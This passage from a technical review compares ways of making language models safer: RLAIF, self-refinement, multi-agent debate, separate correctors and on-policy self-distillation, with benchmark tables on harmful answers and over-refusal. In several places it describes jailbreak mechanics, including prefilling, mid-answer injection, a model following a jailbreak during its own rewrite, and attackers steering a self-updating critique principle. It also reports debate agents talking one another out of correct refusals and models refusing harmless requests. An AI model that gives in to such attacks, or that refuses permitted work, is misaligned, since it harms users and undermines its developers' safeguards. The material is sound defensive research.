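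| Kenton and colleagues | RLAIF; adversarial debate | 72.6% and 74.7% peak accuracy | Mathematics only |

Bai and colleagues' result is good evidence that RLAIF can improve a policy already trained on revised answers. It doesn't show that RLAIF would outperform training on revised answers if both started from the same model, because their RLAIF policy was trained with both methods.

*Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback* (2023) also combines methods. It describes training one base model with critiques on easy problems, rewritten answers on medium ones and preferences on hard ones, all from GPT-3.5. This may be a sensible way to spend a budget, but it makes the types of feedback hard to compare. If the policy improved most on easy problems, nobody could tell whether the critiques or the easiness of the problems was responsible. *RedDebate* (2025) compares debate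 with self-critique on harmful prompts, but the debate setup also includes a memory of earlier safety lessons, so it isn't a clean test of debate either.

None of these experiments compared the harmful answers of a policy trained by adversarial debate with those of policies trained by AI feedback or self-refinement.

### Designing a fair comparison

Many developers could run a small version of the missing experiment. Fine-tuning took Sun and colleagues at least three hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. Generating the data and checking the results would cost more.

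All three methods should start from the same model and use the same training prompts and constitution. The starting model should follow instructions but still give harmful answers fairly often, to leave room for improvement. One model should do all the judging, criticising and arguing, so that no method benefits from a stronger model. The developer can then turn each method's output into preference pairs and train with DPO, giving every method the same number of attempts to find a good β. This would test debate as a source of labels, but training the critic with its own rewards would need a separate experiment.

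The methods should also be compared at equal compute. An RLAIF pair takes four model calls, two to write the answers and two to judge them in both orders. A self-refinement pair takes three, for the draft, the critique and the rewrite. A debate pair takes six if a critic attacks each of the two answers before the judge compares them in both orders. With 12 calls per prompt, the developer can make three pairs by RLAIF, four by self-refinement or two by debate. Calls vary in length, so counting tokens would be more exact.

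The results would be easier to interpret with two controls, the starting model and a copy of it fine-tuned on its own unrevised answers. The second would help because Africa and Mani found that this fine-tuning alone can change a model's behaviour. Each method also needs several training runs, because two runs of the same method can differ by more than the margins of error given above, which cover only the choice of test prompts.

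A judge from another model family should label every answer as harmful or harmless, and people should check a few hundred of the labels. Comparing the trained policies directly would avoid the problem of the common opponent. One hundred prompts are too few. The developer needs about 430 harmful prompts, or somewhat fewer if the policies tend to fail on the same ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 10% and 5%. The developer could measure over-refusal with a similar number of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

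The developer still has to weigh harm against over-refusal. Suppose the RLAIF policy answers 4% of harmful prompts harmfully and refuses 12% of harmless ones, while the self-refinement policy answers 6% harmfully and refuses 3%. Neither policy is better on both measures, and a different share of helpful training data might have reversed which policy did better on each. It would be fairer to train each method with several shares of helpful data, then compare the versions that refuse about 5% of harmless prompts. If RLAIF still produces fewer harmful answers, the developer can at least rule out extra refusals of harmless prompts as the explanation.

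## Running refinement or debate on each live answer

A critique or debate loop on live answers needs a critic, a rule for when to start and a rule for when to stop. The critic can be the same model, a separately trained corrector or a group of models that read one another's answers. The loop can run on every draft or only on drafts that a classifier flags. A badly designed loop can turn a safe refusal into a harmful answer, so these settings deserve as much testing as a training run.

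### The cost of one answer

Suppose a draft has 400 tokens, a critique 150 and a rewrite 400. One round of self-refinement then produces 950 tokens, about 2.4 times as many as the draft. In a small debate, three agents might each write a 400-token answer in each of two rounds, and a judge might then write a 50-token verdict, for a total of 2,450 tokens, or about 6 times as many as the draft.

The models also have to reread the earlier text at every step. The table leaves out the critic's instructions and assumes that the question is 100 tokens long and that reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. It also assumes that a model writes 50 tokens per second, that reading takes no time, and that the three agents work in parallel.

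| | Draft only | One round of refinement | Debate with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 400 | 950 | 2,450 |
| Tokens read | 100 | 1,250 | 5,500 |
| Cost relative to the draft | 1 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Wait for the first word | almost none | 11 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Wait for the whole answer | 8 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |

Debate costs about three times as much as refinement here but delivers the full answer slightly sooner. Storing the processed text between calls makes rereading it cheaper, at least when the same model makes all the calls.

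Running the loop only on flagged drafts avoids most of the extra computation. If a classifier flags 5% of drafts and writes no text itself, the average answer takes about 428 tokens. The delay is harder to avoid, because the classifier has to process the whole draft before the user sees any of it. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how many answers the model will give.

### Refining only harmful drafts

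In *Break the Breakout*, Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) tested self-refinement as a defence against jailbreaks for models with little or no safety training. They scored each draft with Dai and colleagues' cost model, where a positive score means harmful. If the score was positive, the language model criticised its draft and rewrote it. This repeated until the score fell below zero or the number of rounds reached a limit.

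The researchers collected 619 jailbreak prompts and sampled 2,623 answers from each model. SmoothLLM, the strongest of the three rival defences, answers several scrambled copies of a prompt and chooses a response by majority vote.

| Attack success rate | Starling-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.1% | 79.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| One round of refinement | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| One round, with the text in JSON | 0.5% | 1.8% |

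Most of the remaining failures happened during the rewrite. The model correctly identified the harm in its critique, but then reread the jailbreak and followed it, for example by starting with "Absolutely!" as the attacker had demanded. Kim and colleagues therefore put the user's prompt and the draft inside JSON, a format for storing data, which made the model more likely to treat them as text to edit rather than instructions to follow. This takes almost no extra work, so it is worth trying in any live loop.

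The attack success rates are probably too low, because the same cost model decided which drafts entered the loop and graded the results. If it missed a harmful draft, the draft skipped the loop and also counted as safe. The rival defences didn't use the grader to choose which answers to change. Answers also stopped at 128 tokens, so any harmful content that would have come later wasn't graded. These problems are unlikely to explain a drop from 74% to 2%, but their effect could easily be larger than the difference between 2.0% and 0.5%. The test also had no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so it provides no evidence about over-refusal.

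### When refinement makes answers worse

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, got the opposite result. They ran self-refinement on every draft and gave the model no instructions about safety. On two sets of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers more often after refinement than before. Almost twice as many answers changed from safe to harmful as from harmful to safe.

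The model often began by refusing and explaining why. When the researchers asked it to improve that answer, it eventually made the answer more helpful by complying with the harmful request. In the barking-dog example, this would be like revising draft B, the refusal, into draft A, which includes a tip about making the dog ill.

Kim and colleagues' loop had two protections against this. The prompt stated that the draft contained harmful content and made the critique begin with "The problem with this response is that". The loop also left drafts unchanged if they passed the cost model's check. The two studies used different models and prompts, so we can't tell which protection mattered more, but a developer can easily use both.

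Multi-agent debate between copies of Qwen2.5-3B also raised the attack success rate, though less than self-refinement did. Yang and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of generated answers, up to 16 per prompt. They then repeated the debates with Qwen models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was safer with debate than when answering once. Its advantage came mainly from the first round, in which most or all of the copies usually refused. In one case, a single copy gave a harmful first answer and the final answer was harmful too.

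Debates between different models worked better. When Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B debated in various combinations, the attack success rate usually moved towards that of the safest model. Qwen and Llama together did better than either model alone. Although Llama was the safest of the three, it sometimes gave a harmful answer where another model refused, and it could then adopt the refusal.

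On mathematics problems, mixing models helped little because the strongest model could usually solve whatever the weaker ones could. Majority voting among independent answers was generally the best method for these problems. A developer therefore shouldn't choose a debate setup for safety based on mathematics scores.

### A separate corrector

A model trained specifically to correct answers doesn't have to share the weaknesses of the model that wrote them. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 examples. Each example contained a question *x*, an original answer *y_o* and a corrected answer *y_c*. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections and left answers unchanged if they already followed the principles. Training minimised

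$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\mu(y_c\mid y_o,x)$$

where μ is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the corrector also sees the original answer. The researchers first trained it to copy answers, so that it would learn to change only what needed changing.

The corrector doesn't need access to the other model's weights, so it can correct models that are available only through a company's servers. It rewrites the answer directly without a critique, which saves tokens but leaves no explanation of the change. If a 2-billion-parameter corrector rewrites an answer from a 70-billion-parameter model, generating the rewrite adds only about 3% more compute, though the user still has to wait for a second answer.

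The researchers put the same corrector on 11 models. On four models, they also compared it with two ways of having the model revise its own answers, one of which used the prompts from Constitutional AI:

| Change in harmlessness | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +9.7% | +15.3% | +26.9% |
| Alpaca2-7B | +24.1% | +14.4% | +58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | +7.7% | −11.6% | +9.0% |
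| Llama-2-13B-Chat | +27.4% | +11.1% | +19.5% |

The paper describes Aligner as better than both alternatives, but the constitutional prompts improved Llama-2-13B-Chat's harmlessness more than Aligner did, and both alternatives improved GPT-4's helpfulness more. The figures compare revised answers with the originals, so they don't show how many answers were harmful. GPT-4 already refused many dangerous requests, and part of its gain may come from better explanations. Aligner was also trained on corrections by people and stronger models, so its advantage over self-critique doesn't come only from having a separate critic.

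The paper gives Aligner-7B's average gain in helpfulness as 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results. Both figures appear to be right, because in the results table the gain averages about 68.9% on two sets of ordinary dialogue and about 21.9% on two sets of safety questions. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants safe answers to remain useful.

### Debate with a memory

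*RedDebate*, accepted at ICML 2026, compares debate with self-critique on live answers. Three models answer a harmful prompt, read one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini also asks the debaters for evidence or clarification.

After the debate, Llama Guard labels every answer. If any answer was unsafe, GPT-4o-mini writes a short lesson about what went wrong, and the system stores it. When a new prompt arrives, the system adds the five most relevant lessons to the debaters' instructions. This text memory changes no weights, but another version fine-tunes the debaters on the lessons.

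The researchers tested one trio of models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and another with 8 to 12 billion. They used HarmBench, with direct requests, and CoSafe, in which the harm emerges indirectly during a conversation. These are the percentages of unsafe answers:

| Method | HarmBench, smaller models | HarmBench, larger models | CoSafe, smaller models | CoSafe, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
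| One answer, no revision | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Self-revision without principles | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Self-critique with a constitution | 15.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| The same debate with text memory | 15.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

On HarmBench, debate without memory did worse than self-critique, by more than 20 points for the larger models. Adding the memory gave debate a small lead. Both the constitution and the memory guide the models on what to look for, and on direct requests this guidance seems to matter more than having several models argue. On CoSafe, debate did better even without memory, while self-critique did worse than no revision. A developer could measure how much the debate itself adds by giving the same memory to a single model that revises its own answers.

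The percentages cover every answer in every round, including early drafts that users would never see. The share of harmful final answers would be a better guide for a live service. The researchers checked Llama Guard against human labels on part of their data and found it reliable there.

The lowest rates of unsafe answers came from turning the lessons into programmed rules that reject matching requests before any model answers. With these rules, 3.6% of answers on HarmBench were unsafe for the smaller models and 0.2% for the larger ones. Most of that gain comes from a filter, so it provides little evidence for debate. The filter could also block harmless requests, though the researchers report that refusals on XSTest stayed low with memory.

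Three much larger models, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers from the start but still improved over successive rounds of debate. Debate may therefore remain useful for strong models, though most tests of it on harmful prompts have used small ones.

### Improving the critic's instructions during use

*MetaSC* (Gallego, 2025) uses a second model to rewrite the principle that guides the first model's critique of its own answers. The initial principle was "safety and harmless". Each time the first model drafts, critiques and rewrites an answer, the second model, usually GPT-4o-mini, reads the exchange and proposes a better principle for the next prompt. After one update, the principle mentioned protecting people from harm and discouraging illegal or unethical activities. Later updates changed it less.

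Gallego tested six open-weight models on 52 jailbreak prompts, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge. These are four of them:

| Share of answers judged safe | Safety system prompt | Fixed self-critique | MetaSC, updated 10 times | MetaSC, updated throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 35% | 86% | 88% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 38% | 52% | 67% | 81% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 33% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Hermes-3-405B | 81% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

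Mistral-7B's gain over fixed self-critique is far too large to be chance, but the gain for Mixtral and the largest Hermes model is only one or two prompts. The judge, Llama Guard 3, is also a concern because it agreed with human labels no better than chance in Lin and colleagues' data.

The experiment doesn't show that the principle has to keep changing. Much of the benefit may come from replacing a vague phrase with a full sentence, which a developer could write in advance. A fair test would give the final principle to an ordinary self-critique loop, starting with the first prompt.

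Gallego also tested eight broader tasks, such as keeping a secret and admitting ignorance, with 80 prompts in total. The average rating out of five was 4.17 with a system prompt, 4.26 with fixed self-critique and 4.46 with MetaSC. These ratings suggest that the principle can adapt to different tasks, but they don't measure over-refusal. The second model's instructions always describe the last critique as insufficient, even if it was excellent, so the principle could become stricter over time.

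Updating the principle during real conversations also risks letting an attacker influence it, because the model writes each new version from text that includes the attacker's messages. It would be safer to update the principle on a fixed set of prompts, have a person read the result, and then freeze it. On most of the models, ten updates worked almost as well as continuous updating.

### When to stop

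Additional rounds take more compute and often add little. Kim and colleagues found that most of the benefit came in the first four rounds. When the text was formatted as JSON, one round gave about the same attack success rate as four ordinary rounds.

Giving one model more attempts doesn't reliably help either. *RedDebate* let models continue self-critique until they had used about as many tokens as the debate. Some stopped improving or got worse, and Qwen3-8B needed up to nine revisions to nearly match a three-round debate. These debaters presumably had the memory, since Qwen did much worse in debates without it.

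Debates can also run too long. In *RedDebate*, the small Llama and Phi models often began with brief, cautious answers and then became unsafe as others questioned them. This happened most often when one agent had to attack every answer and another had to support it, whether or not it was safe.

The simplest remedy is to stop as soon as all the answers in a round pass the safety check. In one *RedDebate* experiment, this removed nearly half the answers (1,686 of 3,600). But the system then had fewer mistakes to learn from, and when the researchers rebuilt the memory without lessons from the skipped answers, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 16.0% to 17.8%. A developer could run full debates on test prompts to build the memory and stop early when answering users. The system should also save earlier versions, so that it can return the last one that passed if a later rewrite fails.

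### Training the writer and critic together

An untrained critic often intervenes when nothing is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to work together, one as a conversation model and the other as a feedback model. The feedback model reads each draft, reasons privately about it and labels whether it is unsafe and whether it over-refuses. If either label is positive, the conversation model receives written feedback and rewrites its answer once. Otherwise, the user gets the draft.

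This design limits how often the conversation model rewrites, but the feedback model still has to check every draft. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary requests, the trained feedback model flagged 6.7% of drafts, compared with 42.6% for an untrained one. If the feedback model writes 150 tokens each time, the average answer takes about 577 tokens with the trained model (1.4 times as many as a draft alone) and 720 with the untrained one (1.8 times).

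The conversation model earns a reward of 1 if its answer is both safe and free of needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's reward is

$$R_f=\alpha\,(R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}})\,L+\lambda L+\gamma F$$

*R*_before and *R*_after are the conversation model's rewards for the draft and the rewrite. *L* is 1 if both labels match those of an AI judge, and *F* is 1 if the feedback has the required format. The constants α, λ and γ set the weight of each part. If feedback turns draft A into answer C, the conversation model's reward rises from 0 to 1, so the feedback model gains α from the first term. If the feedback only produces draft B, a needless refusal, the first term is zero because B's reward is also 0. The feedback model and the conversation model therefore benefit from the same outcome, whereas in adversarial debate the critic gains when the judge rejects the answer.

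Zhang and colleagues first trained only the feedback model, then trained both models with λ set to zero, which removed the reward for correct labels. Most drafts were already good by the second stage, so that reward could have taught the feedback model to approve everything. But without it, the feedback model gets the same reward for wrongly flagging a good answer as for leaving it alone. This may be why the system flagged 43.1% of drafts on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 29.9% after the first stage alone.

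The researchers measured harmful answers on three sets of attacks and refusals on two sets of harmless prompts. These are the averages:

| Method | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Starting model with Llama Guard 4 as a filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Untrained feedback loop | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without a feedback model | 12.2% | 8.6% |
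| Reinforcement learning with Llama Guard 4 as a filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Both models trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter could only replace answers with refusals, so it reduced harmful answers but increased needless refusals. The trained pair reduced both. Reinforcement learning without a feedback model reduced needless refusals almost as much, so the feedback model mainly helped reduce harmful answers.

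Part of the improvement may not carry over to new prompts. The training prompts came from the same collections as two of the tests, WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. On FORTRESS, which the researchers didn't use for training, harmful answers still fell from 40.4% to 6.2%. But needless refusals fell only from 6.0% to 5.4% on FORTRESS, compared with a drop from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench.

The untrained loop again made answers worse. On StrongREJECT, it raised the starting model's rate of harmful answers from zero to 3.8%. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the model's win rate from 37.2% to 32.2%. With the trained pair, feedback lowered the win rate by only 0.6 points.

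The content of the feedback mattered too. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model the correct labels as a standard instruction to avoid unsafe content or needless refusal. Harmful answers fell to 7.0%, but needless refusals only fell to 16.6%. The model apparently needed an explanation of why a request was harmless before it would stop refusing. The trained feedback model sometimes also wrote out a suggested answer.

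Its labels were still often wrong, matching the AI judge's on 70.1% of WildJailbreak prompts and 60.6% of OR-Bench prompts. The pair evidently performs well partly because the conversation model now writes better first drafts and doesn't always follow bad feedback.

### Where live loops help and where they fail

A developer who decides that advice about animals must never include sedatives can add a sentence to the critic's instructions, and can remove it just as quickly if it causes too many refusals. Being able to edit the instructions this way is particularly useful against a new attack, or when customers need different rules.

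Written critiques also leave a readable record, so a developer can count how often each principle leads to a change. But Bai and colleagues' results suggest that a critique may not show the real cause of the change.

The critic's blind spots are harder to fix. If three critics each miss 10% of harmful drafts independently, only 0.1% of harmful drafts get past all three. With three copies of one model, close to 10% could get through, which is one reason to mix model families.

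Agents can also persuade one another to give up a correct refusal. Yang and colleagues found two cases in which every copy of the 3-billion-parameter model refused at first, but the final answer was harmful. A separate safety check on the final answer would catch some of these cases, as long as the checker hasn't read the debate and so can't be persuaded by it.

Long disguised prompts can mislead the critic as well as the model writing the answer. Sun and colleagues gave this explanation for their live method's lower win rates on WildGuardMix. A developer could show the critic only the answer, but then the critic can't tell whether a refusal was needless or what a short answer such as "yes, mix them" refers to.

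A refinement or debate loop protects only the answers that pass through it. If another team in the same company calls the model directly, users see the unrefined drafts. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the critic.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, train the model to correct itself while writing. If it detects a harmful passage, it outputs a command to delete the last *x* tokens and continues from there. In draft A, it could delete a 30-token tip and write a lawful suggestion instead, so a 400-token answer would take little more than 430 tokens to generate. Software between the model and the user deletes the tokens and holds back a small amount of text so that the user doesn't see the harmful passage.

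An attack that inserts harmful text into the middle of an answer succeeded 68–81% of the time against ordinary Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and 3–7% of the time after the training. Supervised training on examples of backtracking had already lowered the rate to 3–6%, so the later reinforcement learning added almost nothing on this test. The model no longer needs an outside critic for every answer, but it does need software that deletes the harmful text. Without that software, the user would see the harmful passage followed by the command to remove it.

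## Training refined behaviour into the weights

A refinement loop that works on live answers can also produce training data. Training the policy on that data, called *distillation into weights*, teaches it to give the refined answer straight away. The developer can then switch off the critic, which saves the loop's extra tokens on every later answer. But the training can weaken abilities unrelated to safety, and a rule in the weights is harder to change than a rule in a prompt.

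### Three ways to train

Suppose a refinement loop has turned draft A, which included a tip about making the dog ill, into answer C. The developer can use supervised training on answer C alone, or DPO on the pair, with answer C as chosen and draft A as rejected.

*On-policy self-distillation* trains the model without answer C. The policy, or *student*, writes an answer to the question. Another copy of the model, the *teacher*, gets the same question plus extra guidance, such as a constitution. At every token of the student's answer, the developer compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token and moves the student's towards the teacher's. After enough training, the student should answer without the guidance much as the teacher does with it.

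| Procedure | Text used in training | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Fixed rewrites | The policy copies the rewrites' style along with their content |
| DPO | Fixed pairs of draft and rewrite | The policy learns any consistent difference, such as an apology |
| On-policy self-distillation | New answers from the policy itself | The teacher's guidance makes it too cautious, or hardly changes it |

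In Gallego's jailbreak experiment, DPO on pairs of drafts and rewrites did far better than supervised training on the rewrites alone. The 2026 studies in this section compare self-distillation with supervised training and reinforcement learning, but not with DPO on such pairs, so it is unclear whether DPO or self-distillation would work better.

### The safety tax

Safety training can especially damage *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-7B on about 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal, a dataset of brief reasoning followed by refusals. The safety tax was severe, with the model's average score on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge falling from 57.8% to 18.5%.

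The researchers suspected that the wording of the safety data caused the damage. Other models or people had written the data, so training on it pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. In Distribution-Grounded Refinement, the model first restates each example's reasoning in its own words, then does the same for the answer. A filter rejects any restatement that is longer than 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, and keeps the original text instead. Supervised training then goes ahead as usual.

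The researchers tried this on three datasets, including STAR-1, which contains reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT, which contains a structured assessment of whether each request is harmful. Before training, the model gave safe answers to 38.3% of the harmful prompts.

| Training data | Reasoning score, original wording | Reasoning score, own wording | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, own wording |
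|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the dataset at 600 examples and raised the share of restated examples from 0% to 100%. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. This is good evidence that the form of the data matters. However, restating short, repetitive refusals may also make them longer and more varied, which could explain some of the benefit.

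Restating the data reduces the tax, but the scores in the table are still 9 to 15 points below the starting model's. Similarly, a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after training on the original wording and to 60.1% after training on its own wording. However, the model trained on its own wording also gave safe answers to fewer jailbreak prompts (82.0%, against 91.6% with the original wording).

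The best result came from QLoRA, which trains a small add-on to a compressed model instead of changing all the weights. With restated data, the 7-billion-parameter model kept its full reasoning score and gave safe answers 98.7% of the time. The control experiment with the original wording is hard to interpret because training seems to have had almost no effect on that model, whose safety scores were identical to the untrained model's on all three tests.

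Xie and colleagues apparently tested over-refusal only on models trained with the original wording. The model trained on DirectRefusal answered 49.8% of XSTest's safe questions, down from 100% before training. A developer who uses restated data still needs to check whether it reduces over-refusal.

### Why the student writes the answers

Restated examples sound like the model, but they are still fixed texts. During supervised training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a good answer. When it answers a user, it continues from its own words, which may include a bad start that the refined answers never contain, such as "you could feed the dog". This mismatch is known as *exposure bias*.

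On-policy self-distillation avoids the mismatch by training on answers sampled from the student, including bad ones. If the student starts the harmful tip, the teacher provides probabilities for what should come next, so the student can learn to correct itself partway through. The student also gets new examples as its behaviour changes.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, train the student to minimise

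$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the student's sampled answer, and *y*_<t is the part of that answer before token *t*. The student is π_θ and the teacher is π_T, and only the teacher receives the guidance *c*. At each position, the divergence is the sum over possible next tokens of *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the student's probability and *q* is the teacher's. Researchers call this the *reverse* KL divergence because the student's probabilities come first. The *forward* version swaps *p* and *q*.

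### One token of the barking-dog answer

Suppose the student has written "Talk to your neighbour first. If that doesn't help, you could" and the next token can only be "feed", "call" or "leave". The last column gives the direction and relative size of the change that one small training step makes to each token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the divergence | Push on the logit |
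|---|---|---|---|---|
| "feed" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 × log(0.60/0.05) = 1.49 | −0.78 |
| "call" | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 × log(0.30/0.85) = −0.31 | +0.67 |
| "leave" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.12 |

The total is 1.18, nearly all of it from "feed", to which the student assigns a much higher probability than the teacher does. Training lowers the student's probability for "feed" and raises it for "call", as in "call a mediation service". No judge has to label the answer, and the training signal identifies which token was wrong, whereas a reward for the whole answer would only show that something in it was bad.

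The forward divergence at this position is 0.76. Minimising it would lower the logit for "feed" and raise the logit for "call" by equal amounts, without changing the logit for "leave". The two divergences differ more when the teacher has several good options. If the teacher gives 0.45 to each of two good tokens and 0.10 to a bad one, a student that puts 0.98 on one good token and 0.01 on each of the others has a reverse divergence of 0.70 and a forward divergence of 1.59. The reverse divergence therefore penalises a student less for always giving the same safe answer. Wu and colleagues chose it because they care more about keeping the student away from unsafe answers than about covering everything the teacher might say.

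### Fixed answers against fresh samples

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison with supervised training. Its method, OPSA, uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher. The teacher receives guidance that steers it towards refusing harmful prompts and different guidance that encourages it to help with harmless ones, so the developer has to know which prompts are harmful.

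The main rival, ThinkSafe, also uses the model's own words. The model answers harmful prompts under an instruction to refuse, Llama Guard removes the unsafe answers, and supervised training uses the rest. Another rival trains on answers by a 70-billion-parameter model. All the methods drew on the same collection of prompts. These are averages over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters:

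| Method | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| Supervised, larger model's answers | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| Supervised, own answers (ThinkSafe) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation (OPSA) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on all three averages, though not on every model. On Qwen3-1.7B, needless refusals were 11.9% with OPSA and 4.6% with ThinkSafe. On Qwen3-8B, both methods almost eliminated harmful answers, and ThinkSafe had slightly fewer.

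The teacher's guidance made a large difference. Before training, Fu and colleagues wrote 30 versions and measured the *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful prompts on which the guidance changes an unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained each of three models with three of these versions, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. On every model, versions with higher flip rates produced safer students. Three versions would fall in this order by chance one time in six on a single model, so the agreement across all three models is encouraging but not conclusive. Measuring the flip rate requires no training, so a developer has little reason to skip it.

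Fu and colleagues also found that the teacher and the untrained model differed most in the first ten tokens of an answer, where a model typically starts to comply or refuse. That fits the results on *prefilling*, an attack that forces the model to begin with a compliant phrase. On R1-Distill-8B, the attack succeeded 8.2% of the time after ThinkSafe and 0.4% after OPSA. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure.

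Average attack success rates can also understate the risk from an attacker who can try every jailbreak template. On Qwen3-8B, human-written jailbreaks succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts after OPSA, but at least one of them worked for 61.6% of the harmful requests.

### A second test of the same methods

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, tested both OPSA and ThinkSafe again when they introduced their own version of self-distillation. Averaged over three reasoning models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, the results were:

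| Method | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.0% | 0.9% | 68.0% |
| STAR-1 (supervised) | 9.0% | 21.7% | 65.4% |
| ThinkSafe | 19.0% | 3.2% | 66.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.9% | 9.7% | 65.9% |
| OPSA | 7.1% | 9.9% | 66.4% |
| EOPSA | 4.9% | 9.0% | 67.6% |

OPSA again produced fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe, but this time it made three times as many needless refusals and was no better at reasoning. On Qwen3-1.7B, which both studies tested, Fu and colleagues found that OPSA slightly improved the reasoning score, while Liu and colleagues found a drop of almost three points. The two groups used different reasoning tests and different harmless prompts, and each had more reason to tune its own method. The reduction in harm looks reliable, but OPSA's reasoning advantage over ThinkSafe is doubtful.

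EOPSA trains on only about 2% of the tokens. Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between student and teacher, but roughly half of this divergence came from incidental changes in style, punctuation or wording that the guidance caused and that had nothing to do with safety. Before training, an AI judge builds a vocabulary of token changes that do concern safety, such as a turn from complying to objecting ("But", "Wait") or towards checking for risk, and EOPSA trains only on these changes.

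On Qwen3-1.7B, the student learned from an average of seven tokens per example, compared with about 800 for OPSA. One experiment used only the changes towards checking for risk, which averaged less than half a token per example. The share of safe answers still rose from 54% to 89%.

The second part of EOPSA limits the length of the student's answers. Once the student has written a long harmful passage, the teacher is less likely to bring the answer to a safe end, and its probabilities become a poor guide for training the student. Liu and colleagues began with a limit of 128 tokens and allowed up to 1,024 once the teacher could bring at least 75% of answers to a safe end. Token selection helped more than the length limit. On the same model, plain self-distillation reached 83.5% safe answers, token selection alone 89.2%, and both parts together 91.2%.

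### When the teacher is too cautious

A teacher model that refuses too readily passes that habit to its student. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* using Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads both images and text. They gave the teacher a safety constitution and trained with the reverse divergence. On one set of harmful image questions, safe answers rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But on a more general set, judges found the trained model more helpful than the starting model in only 25% of comparisons, where equally good models would score 50%. Its answers had become shorter and more alike. When asked about training elephants for a circus, the starting model usefully explained the methods and their cruelty, but the trained model opened with a refusal instead.

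The constitution had already made the teacher's answers short and cautious, and the reverse divergence made this worse by penalising the student for anything the teacher was unlikely to write. Adding some forward divergence brought helpfulness back to 46%, but the safety score fell to 51%, which is no real improvement on the starting model. The researchers explain the problem by assuming that the directions for safety and expressiveness inside the model are not at right angles, so a push along one also moves the model along the other. This may be right, but the experiments show only that the answers got shorter.

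COPSD fine-tunes the teacher before distillation so that it does not become terse when the constitution is in its prompt. The training data combines the model's original answers to ordinary questions with safe answers that it has rewritten in its own style. Every example includes the constitution in the prompt. The resulting student won 78% of comparisons for safety and 81% for helpfulness.

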